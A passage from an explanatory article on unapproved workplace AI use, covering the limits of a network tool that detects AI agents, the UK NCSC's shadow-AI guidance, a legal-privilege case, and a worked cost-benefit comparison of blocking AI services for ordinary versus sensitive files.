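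Some services are also harder to identify. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its API uses, so a connection to one of them is easy to recognize at any time. OpenAI and three other providers in the test share addresses with unrelated websites. To identify connections to these providers, Agent Detector depends on the laptop's temporary record of recently visited names. In a separate experiment, it could no longer identify any of these connections after 295 seconds. An agent that connected to OpenAI 40 minutes before the scan would probably go unnoticed.

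Software that records every connection as it happens would detect more AI agents, but it would also collect much more data about employees. Current detectors find only some of a company's agents, which the company can then restrict or remove, so an empty report does not prove that there are none.

### The British advice, and the case for strict blocking

The NCSC's advice on shadow AI, published on September 7, 2026, recommends that organizations aim to reduce unapproved use rather than eliminate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and need to openly discuss the tools staff want and set clear limits on how to use them. ITPro reports that the agency asks individuals to think about which AI service they are using before they share data,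 but doesn't want them to stop using AI.

In its 2023 guidance on shadow IT, the NCSC advises organizations to set up a simple process for requests and answer them quickly. Somebody who needs an unusual service should get controlled access soon, and the organization can tighten the controls afterward. If a team already relies on an unapproved service, the organization should find a way to bring it under control, for example by moving the data to a supported platform. Managers should not blame or punish the people involved, because others will then keep quiet about their own workarounds.

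For the salesperson, this could mean getting permission within a day to use an assistant for text without customer names or prices, and a decision about contracts a month later. The advice is sensible for most office work and fits what the Australian interviewees had worked out on their own. But "reduce" sets no target, so an organization would be following the advice whether unapproved use dropped from 60% of staff to 55% or to 5%.

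Some data, such as legal material, justifies a stricter rule. An employer that finds out about a paste can still ask for deletion, which works for most business documents but may not be enough for legal material. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant had entered notes on case strategy into a consumer assistant. The court ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers covered the notes. Entering the text was enough, even without theft or publication, so in such cases an alert the next morning comes too late.

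Strict blocking also has fewer drawbacks where few people handle the data. One Australian interviewee said that the operator's most sensitive systems were locked down and run by a small, well-trained group. Chismon's objection matters less there too. An organization can't list every AI tool, but it can limit a computer that does one job to ten websites and block the rest, without knowing which of those are AI.

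The remaining objection is that staff may get around a block by using their phones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff want to paste 100 documents a week, each saving $30 of working time, and that a block stops 60 while the other 40 go through personal phones.

| | Ordinary drafts | Highly sensitive files |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per paste | $1 | $500 |
| Loss avoided on the 60 stopped | $60 | $30,000 |
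| Working time lost on the 60 stopped | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Net effect per week | −$1,740 | +$28,200 |

Blocking isn't worthwhile for ordinary drafts, but it clearly is for sensitive files, even though it fails 40% of the time. Interviewees feared that use on phones is more dangerous because the employer can't see it. In this example, a hidden paste would have to be about 2.4 times as risky as a visible one before blocking did more harm than good for sensitive files. That seems unlikely if staff would have used the same consumer assistant either way, because the vendor and its terms don't change. The employer loses the chance to notice and respond, but that chance is of little use when the harm is done as soon as the data is entered. The estimate would change if nearly everyone switched to phones, and the 40% is a guess, and no operator in the Australian study could supply an actual figure.

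An organization can lower that share by giving the same people a permitted way to do the work. The safest option is a language model that runs on the organization's own machines, so the text never goes to an outside vendor. Such a model will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, and some staff will notice, but a lawyer who can get an adequate summary at her desk has less reason to photograph the file.
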